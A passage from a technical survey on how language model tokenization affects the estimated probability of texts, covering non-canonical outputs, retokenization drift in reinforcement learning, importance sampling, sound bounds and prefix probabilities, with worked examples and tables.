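| Spanish | – | – | – | 14.1 / 5.2 |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 42.5 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 | – |

When rephrasing, both models produced non-canonical text in fewer than 1 percent of English responses but 17 percent of Turkish ones. The English rates were much higher for spell-checking, for which the researchers had replaced about one lowercase letter in ten at random. The tokenizer splits misspelled words into small pieces, and the model may reuse some of them when it writes the corrected word, which would explain the higher rates.

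All these languages use the Latin alphabet. Chatzi and colleagues left out other scripts because text in most of them has few or no alternative tokenizations, but Geh and colleagues found many non-canonical samples in languages with special characters. The two studies used different tokenizers, and text in a given script can be split in more ways when the tokenizer has more multi-character tokens for that script.

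### Retokenization drift

Reinforcement learning provides further evidence, because it depends on the exact tokens a model sampled. The training program has the model write responses, scores them, and makes the tokens of the better ones more probable. But the software around an AI agent often passes on only the text. If the training program encodes that text again, it may train the model on tokens the model never sampled. Developers call this retokenization drift.

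Several systems for training agents guard against token drift. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes how drift breaks the continuity between successive model calls, because the next prompt contains the model's earlier response in different tokens. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keep the original token IDs throughout. *T1* (2026) defines token drift as a failure of the round trip from tokens to text and back, so if the text is unchanged, drift occurs exactly when the model's output is non-canonical.

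Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 2,048 rollouts from each of four models in three settings: adding three-digit numbers, and solving English school mathematics problems (a benchmark called GSM8K) with and without the usual chat formatting. The table shows the percentage of rollouts that changed when encoded again:

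| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Even in the worst setting, no more than 0.08 percent of the tokens changed. An affected rollout differed in 2.6 tokens on average.

Dong and Qin also classified the 274 stretches of tokens that differed. In 201 of them, the tokenizer joined tokens that the model had written separately. In another 65, almost a quarter of the total, only the boundary moved, as when [H, AVING] became [HAV, ING], and the number of tokens stayed the same. Comparing token counts would miss these cases, so estimates made that way, like those for Gemini and GPT-5 mini, are lower bounds.

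Dong and Qin show that looking for neighbouring tokens that the vocabulary could combine into one is an unreliable way to detect non-canonical output, because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order and may never join such a pair. This check flagged 1,135 rollouts, of which only 168 were non-canonical, and it missed 51 of the 219 non-canonical rollouts.

Reports of drift in agent systems can also overstate how often models produce non-canonical output. Drift includes cases where software rewrites a tool call or reformats a conversation, which usually changes the text. In the examples Dong and Qin constructed, the text stayed the same in two of six reformatted conversations and in none of nine rewritten tool calls. A mismatch can be evidence about the model only if both token sequences decode to the same text.

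It isn't clear how much drift harms training. In 18 paired runs, Dong and Qin trained one copy of a small model on the sampled tokens and another on the same text with a tenth of the tokens split. The first copy finished ahead in 14 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. They also split tokens at more than a hundred times the rate of change they found in ordinary rollouts.

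### Why the rates for one model differ so much

Three of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, with very different results:

| What the model wrote | Non-canonical responses |
|---|---|
| Complete samples without a prompt | 62% |
| School mathematics in Swahili | 32.7% |
| School mathematics in English | 4.2% |
| School mathematics in English, up to 200 tokens, with restricted sampling | 0.24% |

The first figure is presumably for the base model, and the others are for the version trained to follow instructions. The last two rows use similar problems but different sampling settings. Dong and Qin sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability at each step, which excludes many of the tokens that start non-canonical splits. The limit of 200 tokens also gave the model fewer chances to produce such a split. The prompts also differ between studies, so these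 figures can't show how much each factor contributes.

A canonicality rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. A probability claim that uses one should rely on a rate measured under the conditions the claim covers. Even then, sampling can't show that non-canonical output is extremely rare. Qwen3-8B produced none in 2,048 chat-format rollouts, but if those rollouts are independent, the upper end of the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval is still about 0.18 percent.

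### How this fits with small gaps for given texts

These results may seem to contradict the finding that the canonical tokenization usually holds almost all of a text's probability. Geh and colleagues noticed the tension in their own results. The two kinds of measurement are linked by an exact formula. If s(x) is the canonical share of a text x and P(x) is its string probability, then

$$Z = \sum_x p(\tau(x)) = \sum_x P(x)\, s(x)$$

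The canonicality rate, Z, is the average canonical share across texts, weighted by how often the model writes each one. If every text had a share of 99 percent, Z would be 0.99. A rate of 0.38 means that many of the model's complete samples have shares much lower than 99 percent.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the different units. For GPT-2 small, a canonicality rate of 0.27 corresponds to 1.9 bits, which is 0.5 percent of the model's average loss on a Wikipedia passage. Chirkova and colleagues found a gap of 0.45 percent for Wikipedia text under a GPT-2 model of the same size. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a gap can be a negligible percentage of the loss even when most complete samples are non-canonical.

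The canonical share tends to fall as a text gets longer. If each word has a canonical share of 99.8 percent and the model chooses the tokens of each word independently, a 500-word text has a share of 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Most samples of that length would fail the round-trip test, even though a test of individual words or short answers would show almost no gap.

Non-canonical output is also spread over many different token pairs. Vieira and colleagues listed the non-canonical pairs that each model produced most often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most frequent was a pair of wide spaces used in East Asian text, which occurred about once in 100 samples. The ten most frequent pairs together occurred about once in 60 samples, so they can explain only a small part of the 62 percent. The rest must come from many rarer pairs, such as [ membr, anes] and [ Pro, phet].

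The rate of non-canonical output also depends on the kind of text. Studies of existing texts often use well-edited English, whereas unprompted samples include code, foreign languages and odd formatting. Formatting alone can have a large effect. For one Wikipedia passage with repeated line breaks and spaces around its punctuation, GPT-2 assigned only 2.7 percent of the passage's probability to the canonical tokenization.

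Z is an average weighted by probability, so a developer can't infer the canonical share of a particular harmful text from it and has to calculate that share separately. A text with a probability of one in a billion contributes at most one billionth to Z, so its canonical share could be close to zero even if Z were 0.999. A short text can also have a canonical share near 100 percent under a model with a low Z.

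### How slips add up over a long response

Once a response becomes non-canonical, it usually stays that way. Chatzi and colleagues prove that, under BPE and two other common tokenization methods, adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence never makes it canonical. The result still holds with a pre-tokenizer if, whenever the pre-tokenizer leaves a string unsplit, it also leaves every prefix of that string unsplit. Some pre-tokenizers break this condition when they handle white space and English contractions, so two line-break tokens that are non-canonical at the end of a text can become canonical once another word follows.

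Suppose that a model slips with the same probability r at every token, independently of what came before. The probability that a response of n tokens is canonical is then

$$Z_n = (1-r)^n$$

| Tokens | One slip per 1,000 tokens | One slip per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

In practice, slips are not independent, partly because models repeat them. In the long German translations that Chatzi and colleagues examined, GPT-4o mini sometimes reused a word that it had first written in non-canonical tokens. In 88 percent of these cases, every later occurrence had the same tokens. In 10 percent, the model switched permanently to the canonical tokens, and in the remaining 2 percent it used both. The resulting differences in price therefore don't average out over a long text, as they would if each occurrence were tokenized independently.

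Slips also cluster because some responses contain more text that is prone to them. A response in Turkish, for example, has many more opportunities for a slip than an ordinary English one. Clustering leaves more long responses entirely canonical than the formula predicts from the average number of slips, and the difference can be large. With an average of one slip per response, independent slips would leave about 37 percent of long responses canonical. If the slips came in groups of five, there would be only one group for every five responses, and about 82 percent would be canonical.

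### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even a small chance per token of departing from the canonical tokenization could make most of their complete outputs non-canonical. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. Chatzi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini at its minimum reasoning setting and excluded the hidden reasoning from their token counts. Dong and Qin tested two Qwen3 models, which can reason at length, but stopped generation after 200 tokens.

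A rough extrapolation from the short answers treats a 10,000-token response as 50 independent answers of 200 tokens each. At the rates Dong and Qin found for mathematics problems, about 88 percent of such responses would be canonical from Llama 3.1 8B without the chat format, but only 7 percent from Qwen2.5-0.5B with it. Both figures could be too low if non-canonical output clusters in the same responses, or too high if long reasoning contains more unusual text than short answers.

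Non-canonical tokens in the reasoning don't necessarily make the answer's tokens non-canonical. If a claim concerns only the final answer, a researcher can run the round-trip test on the answer alone, but computing the answer's probability still requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could precede it, however that reasoning is tokenized.

It is also unknown whether reinforcement learning makes non-canonical output more or less common. Dong and Qin sampled from each model before their own training began, so their audit can't show whether training changed the rate. The rate could plausibly rise in systems that keep the sampled tokens, as *Polar* and *ProRL Agent* do, because a non-canonical sequence becomes more probable whenever that response earns a high score. Systems that encode the text again reinforce the canonical version instead. A developer could test for a change by sampling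 from the same prompts before and after training, with the same settings and length limit, and comparing the rates.

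## Adding up the tokenizations of one text

A string's probability is the probability of its canonical tokenization plus the probabilities of all its other tokenizations. A compact graph can represent every tokenization of even a long text, and counting them is fast, but summing their probabilities under a language model is much harder. An exact sum is practical for a name or a short phrase, but longer texts usually require an estimate or a bound.

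### The tokenization lattice

A tokenization lattice is a graph whose paths from start to end are exactly the tokenizations of one text. It has a node for each position in the text, including the start and the end. An edge connects two positions if the characters between them form a token in the vocabulary.

The number of paths can be calculated backwards from the end. If T(u) is the number of ways to tokenize the text after position u, then T is 1 at the end of the text, and everywhere else

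$$T(u) = \sum_{v:\ u \to v} T(v)$$

where the sum covers every position v that one token can reach from u. The table applies this to "cab", with the vocabulary a, ab, b, c, ca and cab.

| Position | Text still to come | Possible next tokens | Tokenizations of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (none) | (none) | 1 |
| 2 | b | b | 1 |
| 1 | ab | a, ab | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0 | cab | c, ca, cab | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

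The same calculation gives nine tokenizations for "lower" after the four merges in the byte-pair encoding example. The number of outgoing edges at each position is at most the length of the longest token in characters, which is 16 for Llama 2 according to Pohl and colleagues. The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, even though the number of tokenizations grows exponentially. Many current tokenizers have tokens that end partway through a character, such as an emoji, so the positions for these tokenizers should be bytes.

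The counts also let a program draw a tokenization uniformly at random. Ghosh and Jyothi choose each edge with probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the tokenization after it. For "cab", the program would start with [c] half the time, because two of the four tokenizations begin that way, and with [ca] or [cab] a quarter of the time each.

### Why the model's probabilities don't fit on the lattice

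If every token had a fixed probability, the same backward calculation would give the string's probability. The program would multiply by the probability of each edge's token before adding. Geh and colleagues note that a modified lattice also works for a model in which each token depends only on the one before it.

In a large language model, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. The paths [ca] and [c, a] both lead to position 2 of "cab", where only the token b remains. In the earlier example, b has a probability of 0.05 after [ca] and 0.1 after [c, a], so no single number on the edge for b would be correct, and the program has to keep the two paths separate. The lattice then becomes a tree with a separate branch for every tokenization and is no longer compact.

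### What the hardness results prove

Geh and colleagues prove that these computations are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a text has any tokenization with a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Computing the string probability is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of such a problem.

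Both proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that K conditions all hold. Each condition has a form like "A or B or not C". Geh and colleagues translate the problem into a text of n copies of "abc" followed by K copies of "d". The vocabulary contains only a, ab, bc, c and d. Each "abc" must be tokenized as either [a, bc] or [ab, c], so each tokenization of the text corresponds to one way of setting the variables.

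They then define a model that gives each "d" a probability of 0.9 if the earlier tokens satisfy the corresponding condition, and a much lower probability otherwise. Some tokenization has a probability above the chosen threshold exactly when the logic problem has a solution. To handle the sum, they change the model so that a "d" is almost certain after a satisfied condition and almost impossible after a violated one. Every solution then contributes nearly the same amount, A, and all the other tokenizations together contribute less than half of A. Dividing the string probability by A and rounding gives the number of solutions.

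No method can compute the string probability quickly for every text and every model unless all such problems turn out to be easy. Approximating it doesn't help in the worst case. In this construction, the sum is more than 2ᴷ times larger when the logic problem has one solution than when it has none, so even a very crude approximation would solve the problem.

These results describe how the work grows with length, so they imply little about any particular short string. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations under Llama 2, and a program can score them all. Chirkova and colleagues did this for phrases of up to 25 characters, each with fewer than a million tokenizations. The proofs also use a model built specially for each logic problem, so they don't show that the sum is hard to approximate for an existing model, which usually puts most of the probability on a few sequences.

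But exact methods quickly become impractical. Geh and colleagues searched the lattice for a tokenization more probable than the canonical one, and abandoned each path once its probability fell below the canonical tokenization's. They lengthened a sentence word by word and allowed up to an hour per search. Search time grew exponentially with the length of the text, and the search returned the canonical tokenization every time.

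### Importance sampling and its proposals

For longer texts, researchers have mostly used importance sampling. The method is the same as for rare harms, except that the text x is fixed and only its tokenization varies. With N tokenizations of x drawn from a proposal q, the estimate is

$$P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[\frac{p(v)}{q(v \mid x)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(v_i)}{q(v_i \mid x)}$$

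As before, the estimate is correct on average only if the proposal can draw every tokenization of x to which the model gives a positive probability. The ideal proposal would draw each tokenization with probability equal to its share of P(x). Every weight would then equal P(x), and a single sample would be enough. But calculating those shares requires P(x), the sum being estimated. Sampling from the model and keeping only the outputs that spell x is also impractical, because a text with a probability of one in a billion would turn up about once in a billion samples.

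**Unigram tokenizer.** Cao and Rimell used their unigram tokenizer as the proposal. It scores each token independently of context, so the backward calculation on the lattice yields the exact probability of drawing any tokenization. Sampling takes little compute because it doesn't use the language model, but for the same reason the samples may be very improbable under that model. The next table shows the resulting perplexity per word, where a lower figure means a more probable text. All three estimates use 128 samples per document.

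| Test documents | Canonical score | Independent samples | Same tokens for repeated words | Canonical included, no duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 23.07 | 22.73 | 22.59 |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 63.37 | 61.09 | 59.82 |
| English scientific abstracts | 179.20 | 179.76 | 176.38 | 175.87 |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 219.63 | 206.89 | 192.84 |

The canonical score is one term of the sum that gives the string probability, so the string probability cannot be lower than it. Any perplexity above the one in the first column must therefore come from an underestimate. Independent samples gave an underestimate on all four kinds of text. For 200 words of Wikipedia, a perplexity of 63.37 instead of the canonical 60.22 means that the estimated probability is about 1/27,000 of the canonical score.

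The estimates improved when the program gave every occurrence of a word the same tokens, because models are much more likely to repeat a word's earlier tokenization than to change it. This rule excludes tokenizations that split the same word in different ways, so the result covers only part of the sum. The estimates in the last column use the same rule, always include the canonical tokenization and draw the others without duplicates, with weights adjusted to match.

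**Word-sized blocks.** Chirkova and colleagues built a proposal that works with any tokenizer and uses the language model itself. The method splits the text into blocks at spaces and line breaks. For each block in turn, it lists up to 128 tokenizations, shortest first, and uses the model to score them given the tokens already chosen. It then draws one with probability proportional to its score. The scores don't account for how the choice will affect later blocks.

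The method takes a lot of computation, since a 100-word text needs up to 12,800 scores for each sample and the researchers drew 30 samples per text. It was accurate on short phrases for which they could compute the exact sum. For "runspiration from quotes" and "Did organgatuangs fly", the reported errors were about 1 percent of the string probability. But for "snowboarding is cool", the estimate was slightly below the canonical score.

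Larger errors occur if the program splits a long word in the middle of a canonical token, because the proposal can then never draw the canonical tokenization. In a test on Urdu with blocks of at most 19 characters, 0.3 percent of blocks had such a split, but the estimate exceeded the canonical score for only 62 percent of the texts. With a limit of 21 characters, it exceeded that score for all of them. The block limit should therefore be at least the length of the longest token in the canonical tokenization. The method also leaves out tokenizations with tokens that cross block boundaries, and any beyond the 128 it scores.

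**One-step look-ahead.** Geh and colleagues used a simpler proposal, which they credit to Chirkova and colleagues. At each position, the program takes the model's next-token probabilities, removes every token that doesn't match the text, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This takes only one model run per token. The weight of a finished sample is the product of the total probabilities left at each position before rescaling. If the text must be the complete output, the weight is also multiplied by the probability of ending there. The proposal can draw every tokenization, but Geh and colleagues call it "greedy and myopic" because it checks only whether the next token fits.

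### Why an unbiased estimate usually comes out low

The "cab" example shows how look-ahead sampling can go wrong. The tokens that match the start of the text are cab, ca and c, with probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0004 and 0.002. These add up to 0.0034, so the proposal starts with c 59 percent of the time. The model gives c a high probability because many texts begin with it, but "ab" is unlikely to follow. The table shows what a single draw can produce.

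| Tokenization | Chance of drawing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 29.4% | 0.0034 |
| [ca, b] | 11.8% | 0.00017 |
| [c, ab] | 39.2% | 0.000102 |
| [c, a, b] | 19.6% | 0.0000102 |

The average weight is 0.001062, which is exactly the string probability. But 71 percent of single draws give less than a sixth of that probability, and the other 29 percent give more than three times it. An unbiased estimator can be low most of the time if its overestimates are large enough to compensate. Geh and colleagues saw this with real models, where estimates far from the canonical score came from runs that had drawn no canonical sample.

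The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate generally takes about eᴰ samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the ideal one, measured with natural logarithms. For "cab", D is about 0.96, so eᴰ is only about 2.6. But the divergences of independent words add up, so a text of 20 such words would need around 240 million samples.

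*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sets out the part of the theorem that covers far fewer samples than this. If the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average under the ideal proposal, the estimate will probably be well below the true value. Several runs can therefore agree closely and all be too low, because none has drawn the sequences that contribute most.

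Large overestimates are less common. The weights are never negative and their expected value is at most P(x), so by Markov's inequality the estimate is k or more times too high with probability at most 1/k. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ thus supports the claim that the text's probability is above 10⁻¹¹, with 99 percent confidence. There is no similar limit on how often the estimate is much too low. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) therefore treats such estimates as lower bounds that hold with high probability.

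### A lower bound from sequences near the canonical one

A sum over distinct tokenizations does not need the weights. Like the partial-tree bound on harmful responses, it adds exact probabilities and counts nothing twice, so it is a sound lower bound, and adding another tokenization can only raise it. Cao and Rimell also computed such a sum, using the 128 tokenizations that were most probable under their tokenizer. On eight of their nine test sets, it exceeded every sampled estimate in their main comparison, which shows that those estimates were too low.

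Pohl and colleagues found a better choice of sequences for an ordinary model, one that makes use of the high probability of single splits. Their method has four steps:

1. Score the canonical tokenization.
2. List every sequence that splits one canonical token into two smaller tokens, and leaves the others unchanged.
3. Draw further tokenizations from the lattice at random, without duplicates and up to a maximum number of tokens.
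4. Score all of these sequences and add up their probabilities.

The list in the second step is short because a token of four characters can be split in only three places, so the list for a text with 100 such tokens has at most 300 sequences. The maximum length in the third step matters because most tokenizations of a text consist largely of very short tokens, and a model gives such tokenizations almost no probability.

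For "cab", the canonical score is 0.0010. Adding the single splits [ca, b] and [c, ab] raises the sum to 0.00106, which is 99.8 percent of the string probability. The remaining 0.2 percent comes from [c, a, b].

The method is fast because the model only scores existing sequences. It can process all the tokens of a sequence in parallel in a single run, whereas generating the sequence would take one run per token. Drawing 10,000 tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence took less than a second on an ordinary processor. On multiple-choice questions, with 1,000 sequences per answer, the method was between 1.4 and 36.5 times as fast as look-ahead importance sampling, and the gain was largest for the largest model. On translations, it was between 2.1 and 10 times as fast.

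Importance sampling gave estimates below this sum in 52 to 83 percent of cases, with the same number of samples for both methods. The rate was lowest for English-to-German translations by the smallest Gemma 3 model and highest for science questions with the two smaller Gemma models. The rates exclude any underestimates that fell between the lower bound and the true value.

One likely reason is that the look-ahead proposal ranks tokenizations differently from the model. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. Importance sampling also draws the same few sequences many times, while Pohl and colleagues score each sequence only once.

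Their list misses tokenizations that move a token boundary. For example, no single split turns the canonical [Hyp, nop, atu, rist] into the far more probable [Hyp, no, patu, rist]. A single split also can't produce the more probable tokenization of "tongueless", which has fewer tokens than the canonical one. Random draws might find these alternatives in a short text but would probably miss them in a long one. Dong and Qin's audit of model outputs showed that moved boundaries are not rare.

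A simple remedy is to list all the tokenizations of each rare word while keeping the canonical tokens for the rest of the text. If the rare word appears several times, the list should include sequences that use the same alternative throughout. The program must remove duplicate sequences before adding up the probabilities, so that the sum is still a lower bound on the probability of the text.

### An interval that closes on the true value

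None of these methods gives an upper bound. A sum over some of the tokenizations leaves out an unknown remainder, and an importance-sampling estimate may miss the most probable sequences. Grosse and colleagues obtain upper bounds that hold with high probability, but in this setting their method needs a sample from the ideal proposal. If the model happened to write the text during ordinary sampling, the tokens it used are such a sample. The method is therefore useful for testing an estimator on texts that the model generates, but not for a text that it would write once in a billion attempts.

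A sound upper bound has to account for every tokenization that the program has not yet scored. This is possible without listing them all, because they all begin with one of the unfinished paths. If F is the set of finished tokenizations and O is the set of unfinished paths that match the text so far, then

$$\sum_{v \in F} p(v) \ \le\ P(x) \ \le\ \sum_{v \in F} p(v) + \sum_{u \in O} p(u)$$

Here p(u) is the probability that the model's output begins with the tokens in u. The tokenizations that continue from u have a total probability of at most p(u). The upper bound includes the full p(u) for every unfinished path u, as if each were certain to go on to spell the text, and the lower bound includes none of it.

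To narrow the interval, the program takes the most probable unfinished path and runs the model on it once. It replaces the path with all the longer paths that still match the text, and discards the probability of every token that doesn't match. In the "cab" example, four runs are enough:

| Model run on | Finished sum | Unfinished paths | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.0010 | [c] 0.002, [ca] 0.0004 | 0.0010 to 0.0034 |
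| [c] | 0.00104 | [ca] 0.0004, [c, a] 0.00002 | 0.00104 to 0.00146 |
| [ca] | 0.00106 | [c, a] 0.00002 | 0.00106 to 0.00108 |
| [c, a] | 0.001062 | none | 0.001062 |

The program can stop as soon as the interval proves or disproves the claim. After the second run, the upper bound of 0.00146 proves that the probability of "cab" is below 0.002. After the third, the lower bound of 0.00106 disproves the claim that the probability is below 0.00105.

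In this example the response always ends after "cab", so a sequence is finished once it spells the word. Normally, the probability that a response is exactly this text must include the probability of ending there. A sequence that spells the whole text then stays on the unfinished list until one more run gives the probability of ending.

The method explores the most probable path first, as BEAVER does, but follows only paths that match a single text, whereas BEAVER explores the tree of all possible responses. Most branches drop out immediately, because a response that departs from the text can never become that text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order lets BEAVER resolve every path above a chosen probability in fewer model runs. The argument also applies to a single text, since any method has to run the model on each matching path above that probability.

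A good first step is to score the canonical sequence. This run returns the next-token probabilities at every position, including those of every alternative token that matches the text, so it gives both the canonical score and a first upper bound.

If the list of unfinished paths grows too long, the program can drop the least probable ones and add their probability to the upper bound, as BEAVER does. In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) also drop the least probable paths when they convert a model's token probabilities into probabilities for bytes or words. They report only the sum over the remaining paths, which they note is a lower bound. In their tests on Wikipedia text with four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, dropping less probability gave more accurate results but slowed the calculation. At the settings that dropped the least, the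 calculation for some models could not finish every paragraph because there were too many paths.

Their approach also covers variations in the text itself. In one example, they add up GPT-2's probabilities for every token sequence that spells "hello" with any capitalization. A developer could use the same method if an oracle ignores capitalization, or if a normalizer rewrites characters so that several spellings count as one text.

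### When the interval is affordable

The computation needed depends on how predictable the text is and how precise the answer must be. Predictable texts need little. Suppose a model has memorized a passage of 50 tokens and gives each canonical token a probability of 0.98, while other tokens that match the text have 0.002 in total at each position. The canonical score is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.364. After one scoring run, the unfinished paths have a total probability of about 0.064, so the string probability lies between 0.364 and 0.428. Further runs, starting with the most probable alternatives, would narrow this range.

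If each of the 50 canonical tokens in an unpredictable text has a probability of only 0.1, the canonical score is 10⁻⁵⁰. After one run, the upper bound is still about 0.002, because it counts paths that leave the canonical tokenization near the start without multiplying in the low probability of the remaining text. Finding the string probability precisely could mean following a vast number of paths to the end. With just two matching tokens at each of 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁵.

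Proving that the same text has a probability below one in a billion takes far less work. Suppose that two tokens match at each step on every path, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.002. Each step then multiplies the total probability of the matching paths by 0.102. After ten steps the total is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the threshold. This takes at most 1,023 model runs, however long the text is. The program can stop there because the full text can't be more probable than its beginning.

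Real texts are less regular. At some positions many tokens match, and a path may pass through a long predictable stretch without losing much probability. The hardest texts are long, have a probability close to the threshold, and allow many plausible tokenizations. For these, the program may reach its limit on model runs before the interval is narrow enough to settle the claim. The interval is still sound, and the developer can report the result as inconclusive.

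Restricted sampling makes the calculation easier because most alternative paths have a probability of exactly zero if, for example, a system samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The program must use the rescaled probabilities that the system samples from. It should also leave a margin for rounding, since the same model can return slightly different probabilities on different hardware or with different batch sizes.

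### Choosing a method

Counting the tokenizations on the lattice is a sensible first step, since it costs almost nothing and shows whether an exact sum is possible. The choice then depends on the claim:

| Purpose | Suitable texts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact string probability | Up to about a million tokenizations, often around 25 characters or fewer | Score every tokenization, or continue the interval method until no path is unfinished |
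| Prove that a text is at least this probable | Any length | Add up the canonical sequence, its single splits and the alternatives for rare words |
| Prove that a text is less probable than a threshold | Short texts, highly predictable ones, and those whose beginning is already rare enough | Interval method |
| Estimate the size of the gap in ordinary prose | Hundreds of characters or more | Importance sampling with word-sized blocks, checked against a lower bound |

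When the exact total is impractical to compute, an estimate should include the exact canonical score and use sampling only for the remainder. It should also average the raw weights before taking a logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower result whenever the weights vary, which adds to the underestimate from missing sequences. If the final estimate is still below a proven lower bound, the bound is the better figure to report because it must be closer to the true probability.

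## Finding the probability that a response begins with or contains a phrase

Adding up the probabilities of all tokenizations of a text gives the probability that a response is exactly that text. Many claims are instead about a phrase at the start of a response or anywhere inside it. A token that begins inside such a phrase can run past its end, and leaving out these tokens can cause a much larger error than leaving out non-canonical tokenizations.

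### Tokens that run past the end of a phrase

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a response begins with "kill" and looks up the probability of the token [kill]. This leaves out responses whose first token is [killing]. Adding up the probabilities of every tokenization of "kill" leaves them out too.

The table gives invented probabilities for each way the response can begin, ignoring any others.

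| First tokens | Canonical | Runs past "kill" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [kill] | Yes | No | 0.00200 |
| [killing] | Yes | Yes | 0.00120 |
| [killer] | Yes | Yes | 0.00090 |
| [k, ill] | No | No | 0.00003 |
| [ki, ll] | No | No | 0.00001 |
| [k, illing] | No | Yes | 0.00001 |
| Sum | | | 0.00415 |

The true probability is slightly more than twice that of [kill]. The longer canonical tokens account for 0.0021 of the difference and the non-canonical sequences for only 0.00005. If the developer claimed a probability below 0.0025, the claim would be false, but adding up the probabilities of the tokenizations of "kill" would not reveal this because they total only 0.00204.

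The error can be far larger when a phrase stops partway through a common word. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello, worl" under GPT-2. The sequence that ends in the token for " world" accounts for 98.2 percent of the total probability that an output begins with this text, while the most probable sequence that stops exactly after the "l" accounts for about 0.002 percent. The canonical score of "Hello, worl" is therefore too low by a factor of more than 50,000.

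A phrase that ends in a complete word is less likely to end inside a token, but it still can. For example, GPT-2 has a single token for a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark, so even the end of a sentence can fall inside a token.

### Prompts that end inside a token

Longer tokens also distort a model's predictions after a text that stops partway through one of those tokens. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, explain this effect, called tokenization bias, using texts made of only two letters. In a simple case of their example, every text begins with A, and each A is followed by B 40 percent of the time and by another A 60 percent of the time. The tokenizer has the tokens A, B and AA, and always joins two As when it can.

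A model that has learned these token sequences perfectly starts with [A] 40 percent of the time and [AA] 60 percent of the time. After [A] it always writes B, because the tokenizer would have encoded a second A as part of [AA]. Given the prompt "A", the model therefore always continues with B, although B should follow only 40 percent of the time. More training data would not help, since the model's token probabilities are already correct.

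The correction is to count every first token that fits the text. A text that begins with "A" starts with [A] or [AA], which together have probability 1. A text that begins with "AA" starts with [AA], which has probability 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 1 gives the correct probability of a second A. Phan and colleagues trained a small model on a more complicated two-letter source, and a correction of this kind recovered the source's true probabilities.

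Real models show the same bias. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the open model OLMo2-1B assigns a probability of about 0.0005 to "ld" after "Hello wor", but 0.03 to " world" after "Hello". In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.98 to " one" after "In the kingdom of the blind, the". If the prompt ends in a space, the probability of "one" falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, because the tokenizer normally makes that space part of the next word's token.

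A common remedy, token healing, removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate a new one that starts with the removed text. This fixes the proverb but not "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer encodes with "l" as a separate last token. With that token removed, the prompt still ends partway through the word, and the model writes "worlwide". Removing more tokens helps only up to a point. When Hayase and colleagues had OLMo2-1B predict the next character of English text cut off at random, it was right 29 percent of the time without a remedy, 72 percent after removing one token, 76 percent after two, 75 percent after four, and 82 percent with a full correction.

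If a deployed system encodes the prompt "Hello wor" and continues from those tokens, 0.0005 is the true probability that its next token is "ld", and correcting it would describe a different system. The probability does need correcting when "Hello wor" is part of the response, because the model may have written it in other tokens. For example, a developer might split a long phrase in two to estimate its probability, then multiply the probability of the first part by the probability of the second given the first. If the split falls inside a token and the program encodes each part separately, the result can be far too low.

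### The covering of a text

Vieira and colleagues solve both problems with what they call a covering. The covering of a text x is the set of token sequences v₁, …, vₘ whose decoded text begins with x, but whose first m − 1 tokens decode to only part of x, so only the last token can run past the end of x.

Every output that begins with x starts with exactly one sequence from the covering, because there is exactly one token at which its text first reaches the end of x. Adding up these sequences therefore counts each output once. An arrow marks a prefix probability, the probability that an output begins with the given text or tokens:

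$$\vec{P}(x) = \sum_{v \in C(x)} \vec{p}(v)$$

Here C(x) is the covering, and the prefix probability of a token sequence is the product of its token probabilities, without the probability that the output ends there. The sum has finitely many terms, even though infinitely many outputs begin with x.

In the "cab" example, the vocabulary has the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, and the covering of "ca" has four members:

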